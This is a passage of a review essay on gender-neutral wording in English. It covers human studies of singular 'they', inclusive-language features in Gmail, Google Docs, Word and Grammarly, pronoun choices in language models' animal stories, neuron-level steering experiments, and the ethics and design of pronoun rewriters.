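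Later studies in the review disagree about whether "they" is neutral. Lindqvist and colleagues studied 411 people in Sweden and the United States, 252 of them men. Participants read a description of a candidate for a job as an estate agent and chose which of four photographs they associated with it. When the description used "they", 68.4% chose a man. "The applicant" also produced a masculine bias, while "he or she" and the invented pronoun "ze" did not. But a study of 123 Americans who read scholarship applications and picked a photograph found "they" to be neutral. Its researchers thought that their younger and perhaps more progressive participants might explain the difference. The kind of applicant could also matter.

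A neutral word may reduce the share of men in readers' minds without increasing the share of women. Sato, Gygax and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Does Inclusive Language Increase the Visibility of Women*, whose full title also asks whether inclusive wording only makes men less visible. Bartl and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that it makes women and non-binary people more present in readers' minds.

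In an older study of 471 American schoolchildren, "they" led to 44.2% male characters, 27% female ones and 28.8% that included both sexes or neither. With "he or she", only 7.9% fell into that last category. In another study, of 121 British pupils and students, "they" rarely brought either sex to mind, and 54% said they had not been thinking of anything in particular. "They" may therefore be enough for a writer who only wants to stop readers from assuming a man, but naming both sexes may work better for one who wants readers to think of women.

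French experiments suggest something similar. In *Neutral is not fair enough*, Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023) compared nouns that do not mark gender, such as "l'enfant" (the child), with forms that show both genders, such as "un·e enfant". They concluded that neutral nouns alone were not enough. French marks gender on many more words than English does, so the result may not carry over to English.

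Readers' own views also affect how they interpret neutral words. In *Sally the Congressperson*, Papineau, Podesva and Degen (2022) examined how ideology affects the way people process and produce neutral job titles. Watson, Beekhuizen and Stevenson (2023) adapted the study for BERT. According to Bartl and colleagues, Watson's team calculated the probability BERT assigned to "fireman", "firewoman" and "fire fighter" in a sentence, and looked at the social attitudes of people who had given the same answers. BERT's predictions most resembled the answers of people with moderate to conservative views.

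Attitudes also affect how people judge singular "they". In a study of 222 native speakers that Batista da Costa and colleagues include, people who cared more about traditional grammar rules gave some uses of the pronoun lower ratings, as did people who scored higher on benevolent sexism, a patronising form of goodwill towards women. Each attitude had its own effect. An average across all readers can therefore hide large differences between groups.

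### How easily people read singular "they"

Whether singular "they" slows readers down depends on whom it refers to. Baumler and Rudinger cite a 1997 study by Foertsch and Gernsbacher, which found that generic "they" could be at least as easy to process as "he" or "she". Readers processed it less efficiently when they presumably knew the person's gender.

In *How gender-expectancy affects the processing of “them”*, Doherty and Conklin (2017) found a similar pattern when they asked 38 British students to rate how natural sentences sounded. "Them" sounded most natural after a noun that did not strongly suggest either sex, less natural after a noun with a strong gender stereotype, and least natural when the noun stated the person's gender. Overall, "them" sounded less natural than a pronoun of the right gender but more natural than one of the wrong gender.

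*Distinct ERP signatures for singular “they” and gender violations* found that the brain's electrical responses to singular "they" differ from its responses to "he" or "she" used for someone of the wrong gender. Readers may do some extra work to interpret "they", but apparently not the same work as when a pronoun contradicts what they know.

A lookup table changes every pronoun and usually leaves names alone. It turns "Anyone who loses his ticket" into "Anyone who loses their ticket", which few readers will notice. It also turns "Mary lost her ticket" into "Mary lost their ticket", which is much harder to read because the name still suggests a woman and a reader may wonder whose ticket it was.

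Explanation and practice help readers understand singular "they". In a study of 150 people from the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, readers were more likely to understand "they" as a character called Alex when told which pronouns Alex used. *People Adapt to Personal Singular They Through Exposure* tested undergraduates with stories such as "Will gave some water to Alex. Then they put down the batons." After hearing several clear examples of singular "they", the students were more likely to choose Alex alone over Will and Alex together. Reading difficulty measured today may therefore shrink as the usage spreads.

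### Comparing models with readers

Tests on models and on human readers both show that a neutral word can keep a masculine bias. Qwen2.5-32B favoured "men" over "women" after neutral nouns, and most participants in the estate agent experiment chose a man for "they" or "the applicant". Bailey and colleagues also cite experiments in which people asked to think of an example of a person described more men than women. Models and readers both tend to process "they" more easily when it refers to an unspecified person than to a particular one, although participants in the Reddit test made most of their mistakes on generic uses.

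The closest human counterpart to the sentence pairs by Bartl and colleagues is an experiment covered by Batista da Costa and colleagues, and its result is more encouraging. In it, 36 students at the University of Sussex read a sentence about a group and decided whether a second sentence was a sensible continuation. Stereotypes about the group affected their answers, but after a word without a strong stereotype, such as "singers", they accepted "men" and "women" equally readily. The nouns tested on the models included more stereotyped words, such as "fencers", so the comparison does not prove that people are less biased than Qwen2.5-32B. However, the experiment suggests that an English noun can be neutral for readers if the role itself is neutral.

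A model's word probabilities can differ from what a person would picture for several reasons. A model has to divide its probability among possible next words, and the result also depends on grammar, style and how common a phrase is. A low probability for "they" may reflect how seldom the training text used it for one person, and does not mean that the model has imagined a man. Trinley and colleagues add another reason, which is that a model may write "he" partly because "he" was the last pronoun in the text.

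People's words are an imperfect guide to their thoughts as well. In a study of 24,863 Americans in the same review, people mostly expressed the expectation that the next president would be a woman by using "they" instead of "she". Counting only "she" would have greatly understated how likely they were to expect a woman. Researchers therefore use other measures too. Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser (2016), in *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?*, list several, including asking people to estimate the share of women in a group and timing how fast they read a sentence that mentions women. Most of these have no direct equivalent for a model.

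Word probabilities are still useful for predicting what a model will do. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured how much four models favoured each of 40 occupations when a sentence contained "he" or "she", both from next-word probabilities and by asking the models whom the pronoun referred to. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher. For the largest model, Llama 3 70B, asking the question reduced the average bias from 22% to 10%, but the remaining bias followed the same stereotypes. The experiment did not include "they" or neutral job titles in place of gendered ones, so it is not known whether the correlation is as strong for neutral words.

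## Neutral wording in writing tools and model output

Commercial software gives users different amounts of control over gendered words. An email program may leave these words out of its suggestions, and a word processor may propose neutral replacements. A language model that writes a whole story generates every pronoun in it.

### A block on pronouns in Gmail

Gmail's Smart Compose suggests ways to finish a sentence as the user types. *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, a November 2018 Reuters report on Global News, explains that after "I love" the tool might suggest "you" or "it" but would not suggest "him" or "her". Google thought the risk of guessing someone's gender wrongly and causing offence was too high.

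The policy followed a suggestion that stereotyped investors as men. According to Government Technology's *Question of the Day for 11/28/2018* (2018), a Google research scientist wrote about meeting an investor, and Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Paul Lambert, Gmail's product manager, said his team had tried several ways of keeping the pronouns, but none removed the bias completely. The block affected less than 1% of suggestions.

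Google told Mashable that the researcher noticed the problem during testing, and that the block was in place when Smart Compose launched in May 2018. KPBS's *Google Tweaks Email Program That Assumed An Investor Was Male* (2018) makes the block sound like a new fix to a finished product. Google may have changed the rule since the launch.

Blocking works well here because Smart Compose doesn't have to make a suggestion. It keeps users from seeing what the underlying model has learned about investors, but doesn't change what the model has learned. Blocking would be much less practical in a translation program, which has to produce a complete sentence.

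Writers can still type any pronoun they like. According to Google's current help page, *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, suggestions are on by default, and users can press Tab to accept one or turn them off. However, writers never see the suggestions that Google has withheld.

### Google Docs and "landlord"

On 31 March 2022, Google (2022) announced new writing suggestions for Google Docs. One type proposed more inclusive words, and another warned about words that might be inappropriate. Docs underlined the text in purple, and the writer could click on it to read the suggestion and accept or reject it. The feature was on by default for certain paid business and education plans. Users could turn it off, and Google promised controls that would let administrators do so for a whole organisation or group.

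Complaints followed within weeks. Vice's *Google’s AI-Powered ‘Inclusive Warnings’ Feature Is Very Broken* (2022) reports that Google Docs flagged "landlord" and suggested "property owner" or "proprietor" instead. It also flagged "Motherboard", Vice's own technology site. When the journalists pasted in John F. Kennedy's inaugural address, it suggested changing "for all mankind" to "for all humankind". It gave no warnings for an interview in which the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke used a racial slur.

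These examples involve different problems. "Landlord" is debatable because it has a feminine counterpart, "landlady", but people now use "landlord" for owners of any gender. Changing "mankind" in Kennedy's speech would misquote him. The warning about "Motherboard" was wrong. Google said its suggestions came from models trained on "millions of common phrases and sentences". A mistake learned from examples can be harder to trace and correct than a bad table entry.

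Vice supported some of the changes, including "police officers" for "policemen", but objected to software that interfered with a writer's meaning. The Telegraph's *Big Brother (sorry, Big Person) is correcting you on Google* (2022) compared the feature to surveillance in its headline, and The Washington Times (2022) reported conservatives' concern that it could discourage free expression. Google replied that the technology was still improving and that the company might never have a complete solution to unwanted word associations.

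On 20 May, seven weeks after the announcement, Google paused the rollout "while we evaluate and optimize performance". People already testing an early version kept it. The notice does not mention the complaints, so their part in the decision is unclear. The notice has no later update.

The complaints show that the errors were real, but not how common they were. Several came from journalists who were looking for the feature's limits. To assess the feature fairly, we would need to know how many suggestions Google Docs made and how many of them writers accepted.

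### Microsoft and Grammarly in 2026

Microsoft introduced a check for gender-specific language in Word 2016, according to Office Watch, and added more inclusiveness checks in early 2020 as part of its Editor service. When it launched the newer checks, Microsoft gave the example of "firefighter" instead of "fireman". The inclusive-language suggestions were off by default, unlike Google's.

The company employed native speakers and language experts in 20 languages to write rules for grammar, clarity and conciseness, and to advise which inclusiveness suggestions would not suit a particular language or market. A separate tool in Word used AI to rewrite whole sentences. It offered three versions for the writer to choose from or use as a starting point, and a block list prevented it from showing versions with potentially offensive words.

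Editor also did not mark singular "they" as an error. Susan Hendrich, who managed the work, saw this as a step towards including more gender identities. But she worried that someone might use "they" by mistake in a job application and miss out on the job because Word had not flagged it. A grammar checker can't determine from the sentence alone whether a writer chose singular "they" deliberately.

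Microsoft's *Grammar settings* explains that in 2026 users still choose which issues Editor checks. Ithaca College's *How to Use the Inclusive Language Check in Microsoft Office* lists separate options for gender bias, gender-specific language and gender-neutral pronouns. Office Watch complains that Word applies these choices to every document. A novelist who also writes job advertisements might want neutral job titles in the advertisements but not in the novel's dialogue.

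Grammarly, whose software checks writing in many other programs, announced suggestions for LGBTQ-inclusive language in June 2020. Its article *What Is the Singular They, and Why Should I Use It?* accepts singular "they" and supports individuals' own choice of pronouns. Users of the current software can turn off a type of correction from the card that displays it. According to Grammarly's *Customize writing preferences*, administrators of teams on paid plans can also choose which kinds of stylistic suggestions appear. An employer can therefore influence which words the software flags for its staff, although the writer still decides whether to accept a suggestion.

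### Who decides on the wording

None of these products replaces a gendered word without the writer's approval. Mistakes are more serious in a rewriter that automatically edits training data or model output, because no writer approves its changes.

| Approach | What the software does | Who decides on the final word | What happens after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Leaves a word out of its suggestions | The writer, from a choice that the company has limited | The writer loses a useful suggestion |
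| Suggesting | Proposes a word and waits | The writer | The writer rejects it, or accepts it without noticing the problem |
| Rewriting automatically | Replaces the word | The developer who wrote the table or trained the model | The error stays unless someone checks the text |

The same word list can be acceptable in a tool that suggests changes and harmful in one that makes them automatically. If the list replaces "steward" with "flight attendant", a writer can dismiss the suggestion to change "shop steward" to "shop flight attendant", but an automatic rewriter would put it in the document.

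Leaving the decision to the writer is not a complete safeguard. Default settings affect how many people see a suggestion, and a writer in a hurry may accept one without much thought. The companies' help pages describe the controls but give no figures on how people use them.

### Animal stories by six language models

Someone who asks a language model for a story has less control over individual words, because the model writes the whole text at once. *Neutrality Bites*, a University of Washington study presented in June 2026, tested how models choose pronouns when a request doesn't specify a character's gender.

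The researchers asked six models to continue a story in up to three sentences. In the opening, an animal said that it must go somewhere, and the text ended just after it arrived. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the destination was a farm, kitchen, river or store. The researchers ran each combination 50 times at each of two or three temperature settings, which control how random a model's word choices are. This produced 23,800 stories.

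A program then worked out which pronouns referred to the animal. The researchers checked 200 of its labels by hand and found that 95% were correct. "Neutral" covered "it" and "they", and a separate category covered stories that only repeated a name such as "the pig". The table combines these two categories. Its last column, calculated from the others, leaves out characters in the combined category and gives the feminine share of the remaining characters.

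| Model | Neutral or name only | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
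| All stories | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |

Only 513 stories had a feminine main character, compared with 9,673 that had a masculine one. Even the 2.2% may be slightly too high, because about one in five stories that the program labelled feminine in the hand-checked sample belonged in another category.

More than half of the feminine characters were cats. There were 3,400 stories about each animal, but only 43 rabbits, 19 dogs and eight bears were feminine. Temperature and destination made little difference. The kitchen produced fewer feminine characters than the river, although the researchers had thought it might produce more because of domestic stereotypes.

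The neutral stories hardly ever used singular "they", which referred to an animal character in only two of the 23,800. The models wrote "it" in 38.2% of stories and used only the animal's name in 19%. "It" is an ordinary pronoun for an animal but insulting for most people, so these figures do not predict how the models would write about a firefighter.

### Comparison with people and with books

The study's human baseline comes from a survey of 1,327 people, who completed almost the same sentence about an animal going to a river. The Pudding's data journalism piece *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025) reports that survey and analyzes about 300 popular children's books, which are a useful second comparison.

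| Source | Neutral, name only or other | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all destinations | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Six models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| Survey, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| Children's books | 2.6% | 66.1% | 31.3% | 32% |

The paper concludes that people were six times as likely as models to write a feminine character, based on comparing the survey with the models' stories about all four destinations. The ratio is just under five when the survey is compared only with the matching river stories. In those stories, the models also wrote fewer masculine characters than people did, although several individual models wrote more across all the stories.

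Books are harder to compare with three-sentence stories, because an author can hardly avoid pronouns for a whole book. The Pudding also counted titles such as "Mr" and family words such as "mother" as signs of gender, and the books contained many more kinds of animal. Still, about a third of the gendered characters in the books were female, and only OLMo 3, which gave few characters a gender, came close to that share.

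The survey participants were self-selected readers of a data-journalism site, not a representative sample. More of them identified as female than male, which makes their preference for "he" more striking.

### Does neutral wording push out female characters?

*Neutrality Bites* argues that relying on neutral wording can worsen bias by hiding it. This worry is reasonable because if a model avoids gender in most stories and uses "he" in nearly all the others, its output can look balanced at first sight but contain almost no female characters. A parent who read ten of these stories would typically find six animals without a gender, four males and no females.

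Differences between animals give this argument some support. Birds and cats were among the few animals that were more often female than male in the books. In the river stories, the models left 99% of birds and 89% of cats without a gender, compared with 64% and 53% for the survey participants. The models left dogs without a gender less often than the participants did. They may therefore have used neutral wording most often where a feminine character would otherwise have been likely.

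But the extra neutral wording accounts for less of the difference than the models' preference for "he" over "she". The feminine share of all characters is the share with a gender multiplied by the feminine share of those characters. For the river stories:

- Models: 34.4% × 8.1% = 2.8%.
- People: 53.2% × 25.2% = 13.4%.
- The models' amount of neutral wording with the people's split between "she" and "he": 34.4% × 25.2% = 8.7%.
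- The people's amount of neutral wording with the models' split: 53.2% × 8.1% = 4.3%.

If the models assigned a gender as often as people do but "he" remained as dominant, the feminine share would barely rise. This calculation assumes that whether to assign a gender and which gender to assign are independent choices, and the results for birds and cats suggest they may not be. Still, it shows that a high neutral share is not enough to explain the low feminine share.

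The differences between models are consistent with this. OLMo 3 was the most neutral and had the second-highest share of feminine characters, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the lowest. But six models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, calls it a hypothesis that companies use neutrality to avoid bias. She notes that most of the models are proprietary, so researchers can test them only from the outside. The models could instead have learned "it" from ordinary writing about animals and "he" from stories with male heroes, without their developers trying to make them neutral.

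Finding the cause would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained to prefer neutral wording and one not. That experiment would not show how the stories affect children, which the researchers suggest studying in future work. Readers may also imagine many of the neutral characters as male, as they sometimes do with neutral words for people, and counting pronouns cannot detect this.

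The researchers recommend that developers distribute genders more evenly instead of making neutrality the default. A lookup table applied to the finished stories could not even out the distribution and would remove the remaining 513 feminine characters.

### Steering a model from the inside

Changing how a model generates text is an alternative to editing its output. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* tries to do this by switching off small parts of the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing thousands of units called neurons. For every token, each neuron produces a number, called its activation, which influences later calculations.

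The method has three steps:

1. Run masculine, feminine and neutral sentences through the model and record the activations.
2. Find neurons that respond much more strongly to one category than to the other two.
3. Ask the model to rewrite a sentence in the chosen category, and switch off the neurons linked to the other two while it writes.

One of the measures in the second step is a standardised difference. For a category g, it is

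d = (μ_g − μ_other) / √((σ²_g + σ²_other) / 2),

where μ is a neuron's average activation and σ² is the variance of its activations. A neuron had to reach a d of 0.5 and pass two further thresholds, which concerned how often it was active.

The study tested small versions of two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, on two sets of sentences, InclusiveGender and GCGender, which other language models had largely written. The table gives the share of output words on the study's neutral or gendered word lists when the model had to write neutrally.

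| Model and test set | Neutral words, instruction alone | Neutral words, neurons off | Gendered words, instruction alone | Gendered words, neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, InclusiveGender | 14.19% | 14.42% | 1.18% | 1.14% |
| Qwen2.5, GCGender | 6.43% | 6.42% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | 22.44% | 22.13% | 0.50% | 0.48% |
| Llama 3.1, GCGender | 10.12% | 10.13% | 0.07% | 0.07% |

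Switching off neurons added almost nothing to the effect of the instruction. The effects were larger for some gendered targets. When Llama had to write in feminine form, for example, the share of feminine words rose from 7.55% to 8.44%. But every change with the new method, up or down, was below one percentage point.

These small effects also depended on the exact thresholds. In one test with a feminine target, the method raised the share of feminine words by 0.07 points. With a slightly stricter requirement for how often a neuron was active, the share fell by 0.10 points instead.

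Two older methods of choosing neurons produced bigger changes, but the word shares can be misleading. With one of them, neutral words rose from 14.19% to 17.60% of Qwen's output because the responses became shorter, even though the average number of neutral words per response fell from 2.08 to 1.82. The word lists also have gaps. For example, "themself" is not on the neutral list, although the instructions for creating the test sentences allowed it.

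Human ratings were more favourable. Switching off neurons raised the share of outputs with the requested gender from 86% to about 97%, averaged across the three target genders. The ratings do not show how much of this gain came from neutral rewrites, for which the word counts changed very little.

Some meaning was also lost, though how much is uncertain because the two annotators disagreed so widely. One judged that the share of outputs preserving the original idea fell from 93.4% to 85.9%, while the other judged that it rose from 98% to 100%. Some outputs were clearly damaged. Given a sentence about a fireman who carried a child to safety, the model with neurons switched off wrote "The firefighter rescued the child escape and ensured their safety." With the instruction alone, it produced a correct neutral sentence.

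The paper does not report whether switching off these neurons affects unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic or answering questions. A developer would need to know this before using the method in a general chatbot.

### Steering compared with a lookup table

The study did not include a lookup table, so any comparison has to rely on how the two methods work and on a few examples.

Steering can in principle cover more than a lookup table because it can influence words that nobody has listed and take the whole sentence into account. But a table can edit text from any source, including a human author or a commercial model. Steering requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers had to identify a separate set of neurons for each model.

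Steering has an advantage in fluency because the model chooses the noun, pronoun and verb together. It changed "The chairwoman announced her decision" to a sentence with "the chairperson" and "their", and it needs no separate rule for "a" and "an". A table with good grammar rules would also handle that sentence correctly, and it would not add "escape" to the sentence about the fireman.

A lookup table is much more predictable than switching off neurons in a language model, because the table changes only listed words and its developer can correct one entry without affecting the others. Switching off a neuron may change words that have nothing to do with gender. A table combined with an instructed language model is therefore a better choice at present for making a finished document gender-neutral.

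The animal stories are a different task because the model has to create the missing female characters itself. Developers could try steering it towards feminine characters in some stories and masculine or neutral ones in others. The neuron study tested only the rewriting of single sentences, so it is not known whether the method would work for stories. It would be simpler to pick a gender at random before each story and include it in the instruction.

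## Removing gender from text about particular people

A rewriter works on text whose author has already chosen the pronouns, whereas a model that makes up a character can give it any gender. The program that Bartl and Leavy used changed "fireman" to "firefighter", "his" to "their" and "he" to "they" in the Wikipedia sentence about Zachary, a fireman who is opposed to commitments.

The new noun does little harm, because "firefighter" describes the same job. The pronouns matter more, because the author called Zachary "he", and someone who reads only the new sentence can't tell whether Zachary is a man, a woman or a non-binary person who uses "they".

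### Generic, unknown and known people

The effect of replacing "he" depends on whom the word refers to.

| Who "he" or "his" refers to | Example | Effect of "they" or "their" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | A firefighter should check his mask. | The sentence clearly covers everyone. |
| Someone whose gender the writer doesn't know | Whoever rang the fire station left his number. | The writer's guess disappears. |
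| A named person whose pronouns the text gives | Zachary said he would ring. | Information disappears, and Zachary may not use "they". |

A lookup table has the same entry for "he" in all three situations. A part-of-speech tagger or parser doesn't help, because the grammar is the same too. Words such as "whoever" and "any" are useful clues, but many sentences have none. "A firefighter left his mask behind" could be about a man the writer saw, or about a stranger the writer assumed was a man. The sentence doesn't show what the writer knew. If it is a machine translation from Turkish, "his" may be the translation program's guess, and a reader would need the Turkish original to find out.

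A name is not enough to establish a person's gender either. Rarrick and colleagues treat names as unmarked for gender in their translation test. They accept "her dinner", "his dinner" and "their dinner" as translations of a Turkish sentence about Beyza, even though Beyza is usually a woman's name.

### The case for calling everyone "they"

In *He/She/They/Ze*, the philosophers Dembroff and Wodak (2018) defend a moderate claim and a radical one. The moderate claim is that people have a duty not to use "he" or "she" for someone who is genderqueer, meaning someone who does not identify exclusively as a man or as a woman. The radical claim is that people have a duty not to use either pronoun for anyone, in which case the distinctions above would not matter.

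Dembroff and Wodak defend the moderate claim by analogy. In 2015 Mark Latham, a former leader of the Australian Labor Party, publicly called Catherine McGregor "he". McGregor is a transgender woman and a senior military officer. They argue that this expressed disrespect, implied that others could exclude her from things meant for women, subjected her behaviour to the wrong social norms, and reinforced the beliefs behind such treatment. They think similar reasons count against using "he" or "she" for the rapper Angel Haze, who identifies as neither a man nor a woman.

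The moderate claim gives no reason to change Zachary's pronouns. Broad neutralising needs the radical claim, for which Dembroff and Wodak offer three arguments.

One is about equality. If men have "he", women have "she" and everyone else shares "they", only men and women have a pronoun specific to their gender. Dembroff and Wodak compare this to offering gay couples civil unions but not marriage. A new pronoun for every gender would be more equal but unworkable. New York City recognised 31 gender identities when Dembroff and Wodak wrote, and even well-meaning speakers would often choose the wrong word.

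Another is about privacy. In one of their examples, John mentions a holiday with his partner, and a colleague asks whether "she" is looking forward to the sun. John has to either reveal that he is gay or let the colleague believe something false. He could not avoid this by saying "they" while most people use "he" and "she", because the unusual choice would suggest something about his partner.

The last argument is about relevance. Dembroff and Wodak say that "She won the Booker Prize twice" implies that the winner's gender has something to do with the prize. They imagine a language with one pronoun for thin people and another for fat people, which most readers would find objectionable. They also cite research linking gendered language to the belief that gender explains people's character and social roles. They admit that this evidence is inconclusive, partly because such beliefs can be strong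 in countries like Turkey, whose language has no gendered pronouns.

The privacy argument applies most directly to a rewriter. Neutralising job applications could keep an employer from learning an applicant's gender, which is irrelevant. Neutralising a Wikipedia article would do much less for its subject's privacy, because the subject's gender is usually public already.

### Does "they" misgender men and women?

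Many people who use "he" or "she" do not want to be called "they". Dembroff and Wodak quote Julia Serano, a transgender woman who objects to others using gender-neutral pronouns for her without her consent. Serano noticed that people seemed to do this only to transgender people. Calling her "they" while calling other women "she" suggests that she is not really a woman.

Scientific American's *Actually, We Should Not All Use They/Them Pronouns*, by Alex Hanna and colleagues, makes the broader objection that many transgender people have fought for recognition as women or men, and neutral pronouns would take away one sign of it. Hanna and colleagues also doubt the benefits, because Bangla has no gendered pronouns, but its speakers ask extra questions to find out someone's gender, and women still face discrimination.

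Dembroff and Wodak reply that failing to express someone's gender is different from denying it. Calling a woman "Professor" doesn't express her gender, and nobody thinks it misgenders her. They also argue that the meaning of "they" is compatible with any gender. A person waiting for a friend can say "they're running late" and then "there he is!" without contradiction, whereas "she's running late" would clash with "he".

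In *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually*, Saguy, Williams and colleagues, including Dembroff and Wodak, respond directly to Hanna's article. They describe an airport officer who thanked every other passenger as "sir" or "ma'am" but said only "Thank you" to a gender-nonconforming person. The omission hurt because it singled the person out. They propose saying only "Thank you" to everyone.

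This is a good reply if everybody is treated the same, but at present they aren't. Dembroff and Wodak accept that calling a transgender woman "they" can now amount to denying her gender, and they advise against starting the change with transgender men and women. Saguy and colleagues want "they" as a default, but not as a way to override a pronoun someone has asked for. So even these advocates of "they" for everyone don't support a program that replaces the "she" a transgender woman has requested.

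Dembroff and Wodak think "they" would be harmless to transgender people in an academic journal that used it for everyone. A document rewritten with a lookup table resembles such a journal, because the table changes everybody's pronouns. But readers would have to know about the policy, and someone who sees only one paragraph may not. Many tables also leave words such as "husband" and "mother" in place, so the document would still show some people's gender and not others'.

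### Does "they" hide facts about women and men?

Neutral wording can also remove the point of a sentence. "She earned less than he did for the same work" becomes "They earned less than they did for the same work". Hanna and colleagues make the related point that gendered pronouns are a subtle way to discuss subjects in which gender matters.

Dembroff and Wodak want to remove gendered pronouns but would still let writers use "woman" and "man" where gender is relevant. This answers the objection for new texts, where a writer can put "the woman earned less than the man". It doesn't help with existing texts, because the author may have relied on "she" to show a person's gender, and a lookup table can't add the missing noun.

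Accuracy may matter less in training data. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, changed the gender, race or age of people in training text to make models fairer. They accept that some facts will be lost and mention an imagined history in which the first person on the moon was non-binary. They say their method does not suit every task.

### What developers want rewriters to do

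The developers of the 2021 rewriters did not intend to impose "they" on people who use other pronouns. Sun and colleagues want people to choose their own pronouns instead of having software guess them, and do not treat any form as the correct one. They hope that models will learn to produce newer pronouns such as "ze". But their program can only produce "they", so it cannot help a user who chooses "she".

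Vanmassenhove and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriter can't change one person's pronouns in a sentence and leave another's alone. They propose adding this ability in future work to respect individuals' preferences. Bartl and Leavy suggest rewriting only generic pronouns, which would keep "he" and "she" in a model's vocabulary and also leave named people's pronouns unchanged.

### Pronouns beyond "he", "she" and "they"

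Offering users three pronouns would still be too narrow. Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022), in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns*, argue that English pronouns have become an open set to which people keep adding. Besides neopronouns such as "xe" and "ze", they describe pronouns that people make from nouns ("vampself"), emojis, numbers and their own names. Some people use several sets or switch between them, and others use no pronouns.

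To look for new pronoun forms, Lauscher and colleagues searched about 127 million lines of Reddit text for words ending in "-self" or "-selves". After they removed common words such as "yourself", 9,075 different forms remained, though many were not pronouns. "Themself" appeared 24,697 times and "xemself" 24 times, while most forms appeared only once. Any fixed list would miss some of the rare forms.

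They also asked 39 adults, most of them non-binary, to rate five principles for language software on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Don't assume someone's identity or pronouns.
- Handle neopronouns as well as established pronouns.
- Accept pronouns that the software has never met before.
- Allow for several sets of pronouns, and for changes.
- Let people enter their own pronouns.

The average ratings ranged from 4.38 to 4.62. Lauscher and colleagues recruited participants through LGBTQ networks, so the ratings reflect the views of people likely to be affected, not the general public.

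A neutralising table leaves "xe" unchanged because the word isn't listed, but language models find it harder to produce neopronouns such as "xe" correctly. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) reports results from an earlier benchmark that told language models a person's pronouns and asked them to fill a gap. Without examples to follow, the models chose correctly 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that newer models did better but still sometimes replaced neopronouns with other words.

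### How models change gender in longer texts

Language models can also change a person's gender when the user has asked for something else. Researchers at Apple measured this in *ProText*, a benchmark from March 2026. One hundred native speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote its 640 English texts, which average 66 words. The writer identifies the main person in each text by a name, a job, a title such as "Mrs" or a family role such as "husband", and refers to this person as "he", "she" or "they", or uses no pronoun.

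The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite each text in a journalistic style and, separately, make it more humorous. They collected the results in April 2025 and checked them with another language model and by hand. They distinguished "gendering", which meant adding a gendered pronoun that the original lacked, from "misgendering", which meant changing a gendered word to a different gender.

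When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the main person less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often gendered the person according to stereotypes, using "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For jobs without a strong stereotype, they added "he" more often than "she".

Errors were most frequent with titles and family words, but some of those errors are debatable. In one text, GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" for a Mrs. Thompson. The researchers counted this as an error, although "Mrs." is a reasonable clue to gender and the test's design created the unusual combination of "Mrs." and "they".

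Other problems affected 2.2% of the data. Eli Thompson, who had cooked dinner for "the husband", became a woman. A neighbour, Mr. Jackson, whom the author referred to as "they", became a family, "the Jacksons".

The models also removed the gender of a few people whose pronouns the text gave. A florist, a hairdresser and a graphic designer who were "he" in the originals became "they". The researchers saw this only with jobs that were stereotypically feminine or neutral. These are only a few cases, but a rewriter that behaved this way would remove examples that contradict stereotypes.

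The researchers approved of neutral wording where the original did not show whether someone was a man or a woman. In one example, a writer mentioned buying a gift for "my husband", and Gemini described a customer buying a gift for "their husband". In another, GPT-4o described a writer who was about to marry Joselyn as a "local resident" announcing "their engagement".

*ProText* can't show whether a program neutralises too much, because its rules allow neutral pronouns for anyone. A table that changed every "he" and "she" to "they" would make no errors under these rules. *ProText* notes that "they" may misgender someone who has stated a preference for another pronoun, but none of its texts includes such a person.

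### What a selective rewriter would need

A selective rewriter would remove gender from the text about some people and leave the text about others unchanged. It would first have to link each pronoun to the person it refers to, so that "Zachary", "his" and "he" form one group. Rarrick and colleagues (2023) explain that a program could then assign a gender to each group and apply the ordinary pronoun table within it.

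The linking should also work for pronouns the program has never seen. Lauscher and colleagues tested this by replacing every pronoun with a placeholder. The accuracy score of a linking program fell from 80.6 to 59.4, but recovered to 76.4 when they trained it on text with the same placeholders. A program can therefore link most pronouns without knowing their gender. The remaining mistakes would be serious in a rewriter because a wrong link could give one person's pronouns to another.

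The second requirement is a record of the pronouns people have stated. For someone who uses "xe", it would list "xe", "xem", "xyr", "xyrs" and "xemself". A lookup table works well here, because the program only has to insert the right form once it knows whom a pronoun refers to. People would need to be able to list several sets and change them.

They would also need control over where the program uses the record. Dembroff and Wodak describe Asher, a transgender man whose new adviser calls him "she". Only Asher's close friends know that he is a man. If software corrected the adviser's emails from a central record, the whole department would find out.

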